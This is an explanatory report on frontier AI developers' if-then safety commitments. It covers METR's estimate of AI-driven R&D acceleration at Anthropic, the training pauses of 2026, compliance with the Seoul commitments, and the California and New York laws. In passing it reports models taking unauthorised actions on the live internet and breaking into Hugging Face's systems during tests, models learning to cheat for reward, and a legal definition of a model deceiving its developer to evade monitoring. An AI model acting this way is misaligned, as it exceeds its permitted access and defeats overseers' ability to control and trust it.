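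Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the pace is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort may not yield twice the progress.

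The early evidence on this was limited. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and found that a staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Later in the year METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result. Progress on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The benchmarks consist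 of well-specified tasks, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work.

The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the uncertainty extends well above and below it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Anthropic said publication could help other developers go faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

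On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, that model probably did not meet the threshold.

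A buffer is meant to let a developer act on a forecast, because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is done. But crossing the threshold triggered very little. The policy's planned response includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development with AI systems checking them for suspicious behaviour, alignment assessments, better jailbreak testing and externally reviewed Risk Reports. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and met the jailbreak goal in October, before it declared that the threshold had been crossed. No delay followed automatically, because Anthropic did not have the clear lead that would require one. The company said it was "evaluating the implications".

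The same finding would have been much more awkward for Anthropic under the 2025 policy. That policy had a comparable threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required protections beyond ASL-3 that Anthropic had never fully defined. The company would have had to define and meet them, stop training, or invoke the escape clause. It could probably have made a case for the escape clause, since American rivals were rarely more than a few months behind, so the old policy might not have produced a pause either. But to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to say publicly that it was setting its own safeguards aside. The new policy requires no such admission, which may be one reason the company could declare the threshold met based on a forecast.

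### The halts of 2026

Leading developers stopped some training in 2026, but not because a model had crossed a capability threshold. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. At the start of September Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat to get it.

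These pauses came after harm or near-harm had already happened, which if-then commitments were meant to prevent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company found out only through a review prompted by OpenAI's breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the halts but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions".

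On 30 November Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without an incident. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No finished model was waiting, though some coverage described the delay as a pause on a release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. That has the form of an if-then commitment, with training waiting on safeguards. But Anthropic set the condition shortly before applying it, and Amodei's explanation does not mention the research threshold that the company had declared met three weeks earlier. The delay was the kind of judgement that version 3.4 leaves the company free to make.

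The pause was also a real but bearable setback for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the news. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

A delay to meet a standard is only as useful as the standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on the company's beliefs, so no outside test can trigger it. In January Anthropic will decide for itself whether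 its security and alignment have improved enough to begin training.

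## Who holds developers to their commitments

Anthropic has also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea brokered and announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. When the commitments were announced, sixteen companies had each agreed to publish an if-then policy by a fixed date.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

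Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. If it can't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As written, this is stricter than ARC Evals' proposal or Anthropic's policy, because it makes no exception for cases where a rival is careless.

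The companies set the thresholds themselves, though they are supposed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Outsiders should in principle be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company makes the decisive assessment. A signatory that does nothing faces no penalty, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. In the UK government's release, Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

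Governments also made a commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed the next day to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard for judging each company's own. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, and at the end of 2025 companies were still using thresholds they had written themselves.

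### Who kept the promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated in December) compares the twelve policies that companies had published. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six policies, from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all three. All twenty signatories had agreed to these three elements in Seoul, but fewer than a third had them in a published policy.

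Six signatories had published no safety policy, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. When the UK government announced the agreement, it had singled out Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute as evidence of the agreement's global reach.

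The deadline seems to have worked on the companies that were going to comply, and then stopped having an effect. METR (2025) had already counted the same twelve policies in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

Because companies write their own thresholds, a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On one reading of Meta's wording, a model that was only as dangerous as a rival model might not cross the threshold, because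 attackers could already use the rival model.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

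That last result echoes Campos's 2023 complaint, which is no coincidence, since he co-authored the paper and helped write the framework its criteria come from. The criteria are demanding for a field this young. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, not whether the commitments are any good or whether anyone follows them.

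The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. On frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell what separates a C from a C+. Z.ai earned its D- without a published framework, largely because of the Chinese rules it operates under.

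The case of xAI shows how much an assessment depends on its method. METR counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. The institute's panel concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's thresholds are among the more quantitative, so precise numbers evidently don't help much if the company doesn't have to act when a threshold is crossed.

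### Breaking a promise that allows for change

The missing frameworks are the clearest breach of the Seoul commitments. It is less clear whether the retreat from pausing is also a breach. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

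When Anthropic dropped its own pledge in version 3.0, it argued that one company pausing alone might make the world less safe. Whether it also broke its Seoul commitment depends on a sentence near the top of that text, under which the signatories' "approaches", including the promise not to develop or deploy, "may evolve in the future" as long as they explain the change publicly. Anthropic explained its change at length, so it has a decent defence. Any company that abandoned the central promise and published its reasons could use the same defence.

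This is the main reason for calling such commitments unenforceable. Karnofsky largely agreed in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay, writing that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper to build, which would bring in developers who had made no commitments. Partial enforcement could then leave careful companies worse off than careless ones.

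One reply is that reputation can partly substitute for a penalty. Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

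*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, made in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66 per cent. The other ten averaged about 41 per cent, and none scored above 60. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. The forum publishes guidance to help with compliance, which may explain part of the gap between members and non-members. Even so, public promises seem to influence mostly companies that already care about their reputation for keeping them.

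Outside reviewers can also check whether developers keep their commitments. Anthropic has gone further than most by hosting METR's staff, but those staff had no power to stop anything. Few companies have an equivalent internal check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they scored a zero for internal audit. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

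### Laws that borrow the companies' own rules

Karnofsky meant the voluntary stage to be temporary. In September 2024 he sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years, while those that already had them learned what worked. Formal standards and third-party audits would follow. Once practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", governments could base regulations on the commitments that had proved practical.

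Legislation arrived sooner than that. California enacted its law almost exactly a year after the essay, before the standards and audits that were supposed to come first were in place. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found that frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Legislators had few proven practices to turn into rules, and mostly required companies to have a framework and follow it.

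The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in constraining what a framework contains. It places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories define their own tiers of risk, but under the passage quoted by METR, the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. A company therefore can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

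California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The law doesn't set any capability threshold or require a pause when a model crosses one.

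The law makes it harder for a company to change its framework quietly, because the company must publish any materially altered version, with a justification, within thirty days. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

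New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this almost word for word, but it requires somewhat more detail in the framework. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they can operate in the state, and they share the cost of the office that oversees them. The two laws differ most in their deadlines and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
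|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In both states the penalties apply to a company that breaks its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis and the text of the RAISE Act. This is the best answer to the charge that if-then commitments are unenforceable, because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise it made on its website. The fines are small, however. SB 53's maximum of $1 million, which amendments cut from $10 million according to another California Legislature analysis, is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law could cover.

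The same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause harm. Under the final definition, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A stolen model could still cause harm long after the theft. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

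Another weakness is that the penalty depends on the company's own words. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is legally unclear, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing. An attorney general could probably enforce a flat promise to stop training at a stated threshold, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a company had failed to "strongly consider" stopping, the wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework. The laws therefore give cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer promises. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers partly counteracts this, but the American laws have no similar requirement.

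The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. That is a fair argument against writing today's virology tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to say what they will do when their own tests come back positive.

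By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a law on the most advanced models, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York is still setting up its enforcement bodies. Its AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These bodies will supervise company policies that change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

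### Washington

Congress has passed no comparable law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order came under an export-control directive and cited national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The order was much stronger enforcement than anything in the state laws, but it did not rely on triggers announced in advance, as if-then commitments do.

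The White House then returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

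In November, Amodei proposed something more demanding, outlining a federal law with five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. A legal requirement would matter most for companies that have declined to go that far voluntarily.

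He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. He calls liability a vital tool but doubts that it is enough on its own. A lawsuit can make a company pay for a catastrophe only if courts still function afterward and the company can afford the damages.
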